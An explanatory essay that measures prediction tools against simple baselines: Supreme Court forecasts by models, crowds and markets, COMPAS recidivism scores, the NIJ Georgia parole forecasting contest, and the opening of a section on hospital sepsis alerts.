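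The model's probabilities are useful beyond the number of right answers they produce. Its Brier score for votes was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with the 0.35 of a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time. A fairer baseline gives every vote the term's base rate of 65.5% and scores 0.23. The model's Brier skill score is about 25% against that baseline, compared with 51% against the certain forecaster. For cases, the model scored 0.16 and the base rate scores 0.20, a skill score of 18%. The model was also right in every case where its confidence was at least 75%, so a user would have some idea of which predictions to trust.

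### Votes and winners

The crowd was seven points more accurate than the Stiglitz model on votes but six points less accurate on cases. The two measures can differ because the justices in the middle decide the result. In a 5–4 ruling, a forecaster who misjudges only one member of the majority predicts eight of the nine votes correctly but picks the wrong winner.

Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, tests simple prediction rules on 56 signed decisions and 495 votes from the 2025 term. One rule is "always pick the petitioner". The petitioner is the party that asked for review and wants the lower ruling reversed, so this is essentially "always reverse". Feldman says the petitioner has historically won at least 66% of the time. He compares the rule with the number of words and speaking turns that the justices direct at each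 side, and with scores that place each justice on a left–right scale. He cautions that the petitioner rule may pick many winners while explaining little about how justices behave.

A forecaster can also get most votes right without knowing anything about individual justices. In the 56 signed decisions of the 2024 term, the average majority was about seven and a half justices, according to Truscott and Feldman's figures. A forecaster who knew only which side would win each case, and predicted that all nine justices would vote for it, would get about 83% of the votes right, slightly more than the crowd did.

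Justices also vote in blocs. In that term Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas were on the same side 97% of the time, and Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson 94%. A forecaster who predicts Alito's vote correctly will nearly always get Thomas's right too. The 501 votes in Stiglitz's test therefore contain much less information than 501 separate cases would, and a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be far too narrow.

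Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, found both problems in general-purpose language models. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. They found some predictions surprisingly accurate but concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the court's ordinary ideological line-ups, which a model can reproduce without analyzing the case. Comparing the models with a baseline that assigns each justice their bloc's usual vote would show how much of the accuracy those line-ups don't explain.

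The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court later settled on narrow, technical grounds. Such splits are less common than news coverage suggests. In the 2024 term, the three liberal justices dissented together in a 6–3 ruling in only 9% of cases, while 42% of cases were unanimous. If a model predicts a 6–3 conservative win and the ruling is unanimous, it gets the winner and six votes right when the conservative side wins, but gets the winner wrong and only three votes right when that side loses.

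Those four models came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. Those questions are not Supreme Court cases, so newer models still need to be tested on the court's cases, with "always reverse" and the usual voting blocs as baselines.

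A single correct prediction proves little, as *Chatrie v. United States* from the 2025 term shows. The case concerned whether Fourth Amendment limits apply when police collect the location records of every phone near a crime. After oral argument, writers for the National Law Review gave the same materials to three legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. All three predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Associated Press thought, based on the same argument, that the court was inclined to allow the searches. The court ruled 6–3 that collecting Chatrie's records was a search, as his lawyers had argued. The AI products got the direction right and the Associated Press did not, but always predicting reversal would also have been right, and none of the three predicted the split.

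### Crowds and markets

Human forecasters have done better than the 2002 experts' results suggest. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) analyzed more than 600,000 FantasySCOTUS predictions by over 7,000 players. They built more than 275,000 versions of the crowd, varying whose predictions counted and how much weight each received. The best version predicted more than 80% of cases correctly, though choosing it in hindsight inflates that figure.

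Kirill Muzyka, a master's student from St. Petersburg with no law degree, won the league in 2024 with 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points. Players earn ten points for each correct vote, so he predicted 484 of 495 votes correctly, or 98%. He listens to the arguments for friendly questions, since justices rarely help the side they will vote against. A league's winner benefits from luck as well as skill, but luck could not account for a score this high. Unless much of his accuracy came from late information, the court is far more predictable than 82% would suggest.

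Blackman doesn't expect the league to regain its popularity. In *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, April 2026), he wrote that interest had faded partly because new appointments had made the court easier to predict. He also wrote that an AI agent would now be far more accurate than the algorithm he helped build, which peaked at about 70%. He knows the field well, but this is his impression, and he offered no test of it.

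Some of the public's interest has shifted to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. The largest court market so far was on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about whether an emergency-powers law let the president impose sweeping tariffs. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi staked over $10 million. The price of a government win hardly moved when the written briefs were filed. It was about 40 cents on the morning of the argument in November 2025, fell as low as 18 while the government's lawyer was speaking, and settled near 25. In February 2026 the court ruled against the tariffs.

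The fall in price during the hearing fits Stiglitz's finding that oral argument carries much of the usable information. But it is weak evidence about accuracy, because we can't tell from one ruling whether events priced at 25 cents happen a quarter of the time. Markets also attract money mainly for famous cases, which may be easier to predict than the rest. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the court tends to release its most controversial rulings. A fair comparison would score the market prices, the models and "always reverse" on the same cases, with the prices taken at a fixed time such as the end of oral argument.

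## COMPAS and a two-variable rule for predicting reoffending

When a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, or a parole board considers releasing a prisoner early, the file may include a score for the risk that the person will commit another crime. One of the most widely used scoring tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by equivant, formerly Northpointe. According to the article *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the tool dates to the 1990s, and staff ask defendants 137 questions after arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime and another for violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

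In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, which uses the tool mainly in decisions about release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters matched the scores with court and jail records up to April 2016. They found that COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of black defendants who had no new arrest, compared with 23% of white ones. equivant rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. Whether a tool beats a simple baseline is a separate question from how its errors are divided between groups, which overall accuracy does not show.

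### The score against "no one reoffends"

The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest within two years. Of the 7,214 defendants in their file, 3,251 were rearrested in that time, a base rate of 45.1%. Predicting that no one would be rearrested was therefore right 54.9% of the time. COMPAS flagged 3,317 people, 2,035 of them correctly, and its overall accuracy was 65.4%. It made 23% fewer errors than predicting no rearrests.

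Those figures come from the file that most later researchers used, but Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that its base rate is too high. The records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The reporters removed those people if they had no new arrest but kept the 998 who did. Barenstein dropped the 998 and recalculated.

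| | Original file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy of "no one reoffends" | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Share of error removed by COMPAS | 23% | 6% |
| PPV | 61% | 52% |

COMPAS's accuracy hardly changed after the correction, while the baseline's rose by nine percentage points, so COMPAS's accuracy alone would not have revealed the mistake. COMPAS has a sensitivity of about 63% and a specificity of about 68%, and its accuracy must fall between them whatever the mix of cases. In the corrected file, COMPAS flagged 1,412 people correctly and 1,282 incorrectly, which gave it 130 more correct predictions than the baseline among 6,216 people.

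Part of the problem is the cut-off. The reporters flagged both medium and high scores because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. In the corrected file, many people with medium scores probably had less than a 50% chance of a new arrest, so flagging only high scores (8 to 10) would probably be more accurate.

COMPAS ranks people with some success. ProPublica calculated that in 66.4% of comparable pairs, the person who reoffended, or did so sooner, had the higher score. This measure is closely related to the AUROC. Northpointe's own study had reported 68%.

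### Volunteers and a two-variable rule

The best-known test of COMPAS against other baselines is Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's file and recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven facts that the volunteers saw: sex, age, the charge, its degree, and the numbers of adult prior offenses, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanors. Each volunteer predicted whether each of 50 defendants would reoffend within two years, and was told after each answer whether it was right. Twenty volunteers judged each defendant. A second wave of volunteers also saw the defendant's race.

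Individual volunteers averaged 62% accuracy. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reports that they ranged from 38% to 80%. The majority vote of the 20 volunteers who judged each defendant was 67.0% accurate, or 66.5% when they knew the defendant's race. COMPAS was 65.2% accurate on the same defendants. In this sample 48% had a new arrest, so predicting that no one would reoffend was 52% accurate. The majority vote made about 31% fewer errors than that rule, and COMPAS made about 27% fewer.

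The difference in accuracy between the crowd and COMPAS could easily be due to chance. They made the same prediction for 692 of the 1,000 defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The accuracy figures imply that the crowd was right in 163 of the 308 disagreements and COMPAS in 145, a split that coin tosses would often produce. When the two agreed, they were right 73% of the time. Both were wrong about 185 people, which may reflect the limits of what a short criminal record can reveal.

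Dressel and Farid also trained statistical models on ProPublica's full file. A logistic regression using the same seven facts was 66.6% accurate. Another, using only age and the number of prior convictions, was 66.8% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. This two-variable model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and flags anyone whose total passes a threshold. On a chart of age against prior convictions, the threshold is a straight line. A young person is flagged with a few convictions, and an older person is flagged only with more. The two-variable model makes about 26% fewer errors than the constant rule, and COMPAS makes 23% fewer.

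News headlines compared the rule's two inputs with COMPAS's 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this misleading because most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and play no part in the risk score. If so, COMPAS may rely on much the same facts as the two-variable rule. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for prior crimes, later arrests, race and sex. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the other 135 questions are useless, but it does mean that a court wanting only a forecast of new arrests could have got an equally accurate one from the two-variable rule.

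The two-variable rule was fitted to Broward County defendants and tested on others from the same county, while the COMPAS formula came from elsewhere. That advantage could easily account for the rule's one-point lead. All of these scores come from the uncorrected file. With the true base rate of 36%, the rule would probably beat "no one reoffends" by much less than 12 points.

Bansak's objection was about probabilities. Judges and agencies may want to act at a risk of 20% or 70%, depending on the decision, so the predicted probabilities need to match how often people reoffend. Bansak treated the share of volunteers who said "yes" as the crowd's probability and compared it with two statistical models that used the same seven facts. The models' probabilities matched actual reoffending more closely. The crowd was overconfident, with too many defendants near 0% or 100%. This is evidence against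 replacing statistical models with volunteers, but not against simple models, since one of the two was an ordinary logistic regression and the more complex one did only slightly better.

### Violent crime

Violent reoffending is much rarer. In ProPublica's file for violence, 736 of 6,454 defendants, or 11.4%, had a new arrest for a violent crime within two years, so always predicting "no" would have been 88.6% accurate. COMPAS flagged 1,986 people as medium or high risk for violence, and 389 of them, or 20%, had such an arrest. Its accuracy was 69.9%, with 1,944 errors compared with 736 for always predicting "no". Barenstein notes that this file has the same processing error, so the real base rate was even lower.

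Like Finley's tornado warnings, the violence score does contain information. About 20% of the people it flagged as potentially violent were arrested for a violent offense in the next two years, compared with 8% of those it did not flag. But the flag was a false alarm for the other 80%, and a false alarm here may mean time in jail.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports 89% accuracy for COMPAS on violent crime, while ProPublica's tables imply about 70%. The difference comes mostly from the cut-off. Lin and colleagues put all predictions on a probability scale and counted only those above 50% as predictions of an arrest. Hardly anyone's risk of a violent arrest is that high, so COMPAS predicted no arrest in almost every case, and its accuracy equaled that of a rule that always predicts no arrest. Both figures are accurate for the same score,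 so a vendor and a critic could truthfully quote different ones.

### Taking away the feedback

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked for the federal courts' administrative office, argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the volunteers had an easy task. The volunteers saw only facts known to predict crime and got immediate feedback after every answer, while judges have to sort through a lot of other material and seldom learn what happened to the people they released. The volunteers could also earn a $5 bonus for scoring above 65%, and some may have looked up the best predictors online. Holsinger and colleagues add that COMPAS did beat the average individual volunteer by a statistically significant margin, which Dressel and Farid had played down.

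Lin and colleagues tested these objections by repeating the experiment with 645 new volunteers, who gave 32,250 answers. They randomly assigned volunteers to get feedback or not, and repeatedly told everyone the base rate. The table shows their results for the 1,000 Broward County defendants. The feedback column counts only each volunteer's last ten answers, to allow for learning.

| Outcome | "No one reoffends" | Volunteers with feedback | Volunteers without feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
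|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 52% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent arrest | 89% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

For any new arrest, the original result held up, and feedback made little difference. For violent crime, the volunteers without feedback made nearly four times as many errors as someone who always said "no". They knew the base rate was 11% but still predicted far too many arrests. Volunteers who received feedback gradually said "no" more often, but they were still less accurate than someone who always did.

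The same thing happened on two other data sets, which included scores from a rival tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). One covered 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state, 29% of whom had a new arrest. The other covered 1,954 people on probation in the southwest, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail. The volunteers were less accurate than both the LSI-R and a logistic regression, especially when they got no feedback.

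Lin and colleagues also gave some volunteers ten extra sentences about each person, on matters such as drinking, education and work, but their predictions barely improved. The regression's accuracy barely improved with more information either, but only because almost nobody in these data sets had a risk above 50%, so "no" remained the best answer for nearly everyone. Its ranking of people by risk did get better. Among the 1,954 probationers, the half that the volunteers rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went back to prison or jail, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74%, and according to the regression 80%. That difference is large for an agency that can closely supervise only half of its probationers, but accuracy does not reflect it.

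So the volunteers' success in 2018 depended on having few facts, constant feedback and an outcome close to 50–50. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. But neither paper shows the commercial tool outperforming a plain regression fitted to local data, which is cheaper to apply.

US evidence rules admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited the 62% and 65% figures to argue that expert testimony based on risk tools adds nothing to common sense. The figures are weak support for that argument. The volunteers who received no feedback, who are closer to real jurors than the 2018 volunteers, did very badly at predicting violence, which is often the subject of the testimony.

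### Arrests are not crimes

These data sets record whether police arrested a person again or whether the person returned to prison, not whether the person committed another crime. Some people commit crimes without getting caught, and police arrest some people who did nothing. The error also varies by race. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's observation that police arrest black people for drug offenses at nearly four times the rate for white people. A model that predicts arrests well has therefore partly learned patterns in policing.

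The definition of reoffending also changes the base rate. ProPublica counted new offenses that led to a jail booking, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. For violent crime, it used the FBI's definition, which covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. A broader definition would raise the base rate and lower the accuracy of predicting that no one reoffends, even if behavior stayed the same. The reporters matched scores with records by name and date of birth and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases, so the outcomes used to check predictions contain some mistakes.

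### Judges as the status quo

A court deciding whether to adopt a risk score would want to know how well its judges predict reoffending without one. Online volunteers are a poor substitute for judges, and the judges' own accuracy is hard to measure because nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have reoffended on release. Outcomes are known only for released defendants, whom the judges have already screened.

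*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a random share of arrests, the judge at the first hearing received the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from a person's age and criminal and court history. In the other cases, the judge decided without it. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward.

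In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to measure accuracy. They treated cash bail as a prediction that the defendant would get into trouble if released without it, and release without cash bail as a prediction that the defendant would not. The records show mistaken releases but not needless bail, though randomization makes it possible to compare needless bail with and without the score. Suppose that 70% of defendants in each group would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. If 50% are released this way and stay out of trouble when the judge doesn't see the score, and 53% when the judge does, then needless bail falls from 20% of defendants to 17%. The three-point difference is the same whatever the true figure is, as long as both groups share it, which is a fair assumption under random assignment.

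The score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions. Replacing the judge with the score alone, or with a language model, would have made them less accurate. The trial covered one county and a different tool from COMPAS, so it can't settle how COMPAS would compare with judges in Florida. Lin and colleagues, however, cite an older review of 41 studies in which statistical methods reliably beat human judgment, and several older studies in which algorithms predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. The results may conflict partly because the older studies compare forecasts, while the trial compares decisions, and a judge who imposes bail may have reasons other than a forecast.

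### An average accuracy of 0.81

Reviews of machine learning for predicting reoffending tend to report accuracy without base rates. Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, selected 12 studies, took the best model from each, and reported an average accuracy of 0.81 and an average AUROC of 0.74. They concluded that every method performed well.

The 0.74 means the same at any base rate, but the 0.81 could be excellent or worthless, depending on what share of people in each study reoffended. The review doesn't give those base rates, so readers can't tell which.

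Its highest accuracy figures are the clearest examples of how accuracy can mislead. Two models of sexual reoffending in the Netherlands had an accuracy of 0.96, but their AUROCs were only 0.73 and 0.77. That is possible only if sexual reoffending was rare. If 20% of the people had reoffended, a model with 96% accuracy would have caught at least four in five of them with very few false alarms, and its AUROC would have been at least 0.8. Predicting that no one would reoffend would probably have scored close to 0.96. A model for young offenders had an accuracy of only 0.65, 31 points lower, but its AUROC was 0.69, so it ranked people nearly as well.

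The average also counts some data more than once. Only seven of the 12 studies reported accuracy, and six of their 11 figures came from two studies of Dutch criminal records. Leaving out the two sexual-reoffending results lowers the average from 0.81 to 0.78 without any change in the models.

Travaini and colleagues found that simple logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods such as random forests, in line with the Broward County results. But the studies in their review differed in population, outcome and follow-up period, which makes them hard to compare. The US government avoided this problem when it ran a forecasting contest in which every team made predictions about the same parolees in Georgia.

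## The US government's recidivism forecasting contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, offered $723,000 in prizes for forecasts of which parolees in Georgia would be arrested again. The institute reports that over 70 teams took part. The data covered 25,835 people who left prison on parole between January 2013 and December 2015, and included their age, education, criminal record and time served. *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) points out that the contest counted every new arrest equally, whether for trespass or for a violent assault.

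*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest whose organizers split parolees at random and gave entrants the outcomes for 70% of them, or 18,028 people. For the other 7,807, each team submitted a probability of a new arrest in the first year after release. The organizers then removed people arrested in the first year and asked for forecasts for the second, and later repeated this for the third. They scored 57 entries for year 1, 55 for year 2 and 54 for year 3, using the Brier score separately for men and women. Because the split was random, the test parolees left prison in the same years as the training parolees, so the contest did not test whether a model would work on people released later.

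### Eight simple models

The organizers also published scores for their own eight simple models, so anyone can check how much a sophisticated model improves on them. Each simple model predicts that a person's chance of arrest equals their group's arrest rate in the training data. One model treats everyone as a single group, and the other seven group people by race, sex, age group or some combination of these. The model for sex, for example, gives every man a 31.12% chance of a new arrest in year 1 and every woman a 20.61% chance. The organizers added a coin flip, which gives everyone a 50% chance and always scores 0.25.

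The top entry for men in year 1 scored 0.19000. Its Brier skill score, the share by which it reduces a baseline's Brier score, depends on the baseline:

- against the coin flip, 1 − 0.19000 / 0.25000 = 24.0%
- against the overall rate, 1 − 0.19000 / 0.21482 = 11.6%
- against the best demographic model, 1 − 0.19000 / 0.21001 = 9.5%

All three percentages describe the same forecasts. The next table sets them beside the figures for women in year 3.

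| | Men, year 1 | Women, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of coin flip | 0.25000 | 0.25000 |
| Brier score of overall rate | 0.21482 | 0.12950 |
| Brier score of best demographic model | 0.21001 | 0.12811 |
| Brier score of top entry | 0.19000 | 0.11390 |
| Top entry's skill against coin flip | 24.0% | 54.4% |
| Top entry's skill against overall rate | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Top entry's skill against best demographic model | 9.5% | 11.1% |

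The forecasts for women in year 3 look more than twice as good as those for men in year 1 when compared with a 50% forecast for everyone, but only slightly better when compared with the best demographic model. Most of the difference comes from the base rate. About 31% of the men had a new arrest in year 1, compared with 15% of the remaining women in year 3, and a 50% forecast is a much worse guess for a rarer event. Knowing the overall arrest rate accounts for 89% of the top entry's improvement over the 50% forecast for the women and 59% for the men.

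White and colleagues published the scores for every baseline, but their main chart of skill scores compares forecasts with a coin flip. They explain that skill measured this way rises each year because arrest rates fall.

The demographic models improve little on the overall rate. For men in year 1, the best model reduces the Brier score by 2.2%, and age accounts for nearly all of that. For women in year 3, the best model gives every woman the women's rate of 13.6%, and adding age and race makes the forecasts slightly worse.

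### A cut-off above every simple forecast

For a second set of prizes, the contest also needed yes-or-no predictions, and it counted a probability of 50% or more as a prediction of a new arrest. The highest probability any of the eight simple models gave was 43%, for black men aged 18 to 22 in year 1, so all eight predicted "no new arrest" for everyone. They therefore had the same accuracy, 68.8% for men in year 1 and 84.9% for women in year 3, although their Brier scores differed.

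The accuracy of one prizewinning entry was misleading. Jegede and colleagues report that a student won $15,000 for a neural network and cited its 67% accuracy as evidence that such tools have "immense potential" to help parole officers. It was the only student entry for year 3, when predicting "no new arrest" for everyone was right about 80% of the time. According to the National Institute of Justice, its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.308 for men and 0.267 for women. Giving everyone a 50% chance of arrest would have scored 0.25.

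The second set of prizes was for forecasts that were both accurate and racially fair. The organizers measured fairness by the false positive rate, which is the share of people with no new arrest whom the model had flagged. They calculated

fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − difference between the false positive rates for black and white parolees).

A model that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero for both black and white parolees, so it receives no penalty. None of the eight simple models was penalized, even those that gave the two groups different probabilities. They still would not have won, because the Brier score also counts. For men in year 1, the best demographic model would have scored 0.790, while the fifth-place entry scored 0.8064.

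But a good forecaster could use the same loophole. *A note on the multiplicative fairness score* (Mohler and Porter, 2021) fitted several models to 9,000 people from the contest's training data and tested them on the rest. A plain linear regression wrongly flagged 4.8% of the black parolees who had no new arrest and 3.0% of the white ones, which gave it a fairness score of 0.793. When Mohler and Porter lowered every forecast above the cut-off to just under 50%, the Brier score stayed at 0.192 and the fairness score rose to 0.808. A regression with a built-in penalty for racial differences scored 0.794. They concluded that the formula rewarded forecasts that no one would reoffend, and that such forecasts are no use to an agency looking for high-risk people.

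In the contest, Porter and Mohler capped their forecasts for women, which won them first, third and second place in the women's fairness category over the three years (*NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*, 2022). Circo and Wheeler capped all their forecasts and took four fairness prizes (*National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, 2022). Few of Circo and Wheeler's forecasts had been above 50%, so the cap hardly affected their Brier scores.

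Circo and Wheeler also show that, with the 50% cut-off, their year 2 model missed about 84% of the people who went on to have a new arrest. With a 35% cut-off, it missed 66% of them and wrongly flagged 13% of those who did not. At the training data's base rate of 26%, the figures for the 35% cut-off imply that nearly half of the flagged people had a new arrest. Overall accuracy would be about 73%, one point below the accuracy of predicting no new arrests for anyone.

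The National Institute of Justice noted that winning entries had smaller fairness penalties than the rest and suggested that fairness had improved along with accuracy. The cut-off makes that doubtful, because a small penalty may only mean that a model flagged very few people. At least two winning teams had made sure that some of their forecasts flagged nobody.

### Supervision records that looked ahead

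For year 1, entrants had only information from before release or from the start of supervision. For years 2 and 3, they also received supervision records, such as the share of days a parolee had worked, the number of jobs per year and the average number of days between drug tests. The organizers reasoned that a parole officer would have this information only after the day of release.

The values were averages over the whole three years of supervision. A forecast for year 2 therefore used information from years 2 and 3, which no officer could have had when year 2 began. Some of that information could be a result of the arrest being forecast. If a man is jailed midway through year 2, he can't go to work, so his share of days worked falls, and a model may "predict" the arrest from its consequences. A random split doesn't prevent this leakage because the training and test data contain the same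 flaw.

The records may also have contained clues about timing. In *Recidivism Forecasting with Multi-Target Ensembles*, the report on the top entry for year 2, Lander and Wolfinger (2022) point out that a large number of drug tests would show that a parolee had gone longer without a new arrest. The data didn't include the number of tests, but a model could work it out. In *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, Walthers (2021) turned the percentages back into fractions. For example, the closest simple fraction to a positive-test share of 0.048780 is 2/41, which suggests 41 tests.

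Porter and Mohler also found that none of the 534 people in the training data with missing employment figures had a new arrest. They suspected leakage and set the forecast to zero for all 274 such people in the test data. If the pattern held there, and their model would otherwise have given these people the average year 2 risk of 24%, the change lowered their Brier score by about 0.003. For comparison, only 0.0014 separated first place from fifth among the large teams forecasting men in year 1.

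The size of the year 2 gains fits this explanation. The table compares the top entry with the best demographic model in each round.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, best demographic model | 0.2100 | 0.1865 | 0.1616 |
| Men, top entry | 0.1900 | 0.1542 | 0.1463 |
| Men, skill of top entry | 9.5% | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Women, best demographic model | 0.1703 | 0.1451 | 0.1281 |
| Women, top entry | 0.1538 | 0.1196 | 0.1139 |
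| Women, skill of top entry | 9.7% | 17.6% | 11.1% |

(The women's year 1 column in White and colleagues' report actually contains averages of the men's and women's scores. The 0.1703 here comes from undoing that average, and the 0.1538 from the official results.)

Skill nearly doubled in year 2, when entrants received the supervision records, then fell back in year 3, although they still had those records. Genuine information about work and drug use should have helped in both years, while clues about timing would probably help more in year 2. By year 3, everyone left in the data had gone at least two years without a new arrest, so the number of drug tests would differ less between people about to be arrested and the rest.

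The men's scores in year 2 also suggest this. Lander's team scored 0.1542 and Walthers 0.1552, while the next team scored 0.1619. Both leaders' reports discuss recovering counts from the percentages. Lander and Wolfinger also found that the share of days worked was by far the most important variable in year 2. Without it, their model's Brier score rose to 0.1727, compared with 0.1675 without age. But the women's scores have no such gap after second place, and even the third-placed team for men beat the best demographic model by 13%. Some of the extra gain may be real, but the published scores can't show how much.

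Jegede and colleagues quote a winning team from the software company SAS as saying that every top model owed its success to leaked information, openly or not, and advising against using any of them for future decisions. Lander and Wolfinger, by contrast, thought machine learning was clearly ready for parole decisions. In 2025 White, Rief and colleagues, in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, acknowledged that "leakiness" might have inflated the importance of some variables. Walthers suggested preventing leakage by supplying separate supervision records for each forecast, containing only events that occurred before the forecast date.

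### Regression against boosted trees

Of the 25 winning reports that White, Rief and colleagues reviewed, 17 used decision trees and 17 combined several methods. The most popular method was XGBoost, which builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it. The reviewers concluded that simpler models had done practically as well as complex ones. But they compared only winners, which the contest had already selected for having similar scores.

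The winning scores differed widely only for men in year 2, where the best was 8.5% better than the worst. The reviewers considered this gap too small to matter in practice, but it is almost as large as the top entry's gain over the demographic models in year 1. Leakage also probably helped most in the year 2 round. Lander and Wolfinger write that boosted trees "vastly outperformed" smoother methods in years 2 and 3, and suggest this was because trees could infer hidden quantities such as the number of drug tests. If so, much of the complex models' advantage came from exploiting a flaw in the data.

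Year 1 is a cleaner test because there were no supervision records to leak. Wheeler explains in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that he and Circo entered a logistic regression that year, with a penalty that drops the less useful variables. Its capped forecasts incurred no fairness penalty, so its Brier scores, 0.1931 for men and 0.1558 for women, follow directly from its fairness scores. It improved on the best demographic model by 8.1% for men and 8.5% for women. The top entry, which combined large numbers of boosted trees and neural networks, improved on the demographic model by 9.5% and 9.7%, so the regression achieved more than four-fifths of the top entry's gain.

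Mohler and Porter got similar results from models that used only nine facts, including age, gang membership and total prior arrests, and learned from half of the training data. For men and women together in year 1, linear regression and XGBoost both scored about 0.192, while predicting the base rate for everyone would score 0.209. The contest's top entry scored about 0.186 on the contest's own test set.

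Circo and Wheeler (2025), in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, also report that many different models performed very similarly. Wheeler (2022), in *New paper an open source replication of a winning recidivism prediction model*, writes that machine learning tends to need very large data sets, and that regression still keeps up at about 20,000 people. He suspects that a short list of simple weights would work well enough for a parole agency, although it would not have placed in the contest. Nobody tested this by scoring such a list against the winners.

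The eight published models leave out two baselines that an agency would want. None of them uses criminal history, so the contest has no equivalent of the age-and-convictions rule that matched COMPAS in Florida. They also leave out the risk score that Georgia already gave its parolees. Jegede and colleagues obtained state documents showing that this score came from a tool for predicting arrests during supervision. The score was one of the variables in the contest data, and four of the ten winning reports with usable information on year 1 ranked it among their five most important. Testing the score alone would have shown how much the winners improved on the state's existing tool. Supervision would complicate that comparison, because parolees with high scores were supervised more closely, which gave officers more chances to find a reason to arrest them.

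## Hospital sepsis alerts measured against what clinicians already know

In the Georgia contest, models could "forecast" an arrest from records that covered the months after it. Hospital records can create a similar problem because doctors order tests and drugs as soon as they suspect an illness, often before anyone can confirm it. A program that reads those orders may seem to predict the illness when it is mostly detecting the doctor's suspicion.

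This happened with software that warns of sepsis. In 2016, an expert group defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection" (quoted in *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients*). About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of treatment delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis.

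Epic Systems makes electronic health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic built from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The first version is a logistic regression, like several of the recidivism models. It scores each patient's record from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

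### The 2021 test in Michigan

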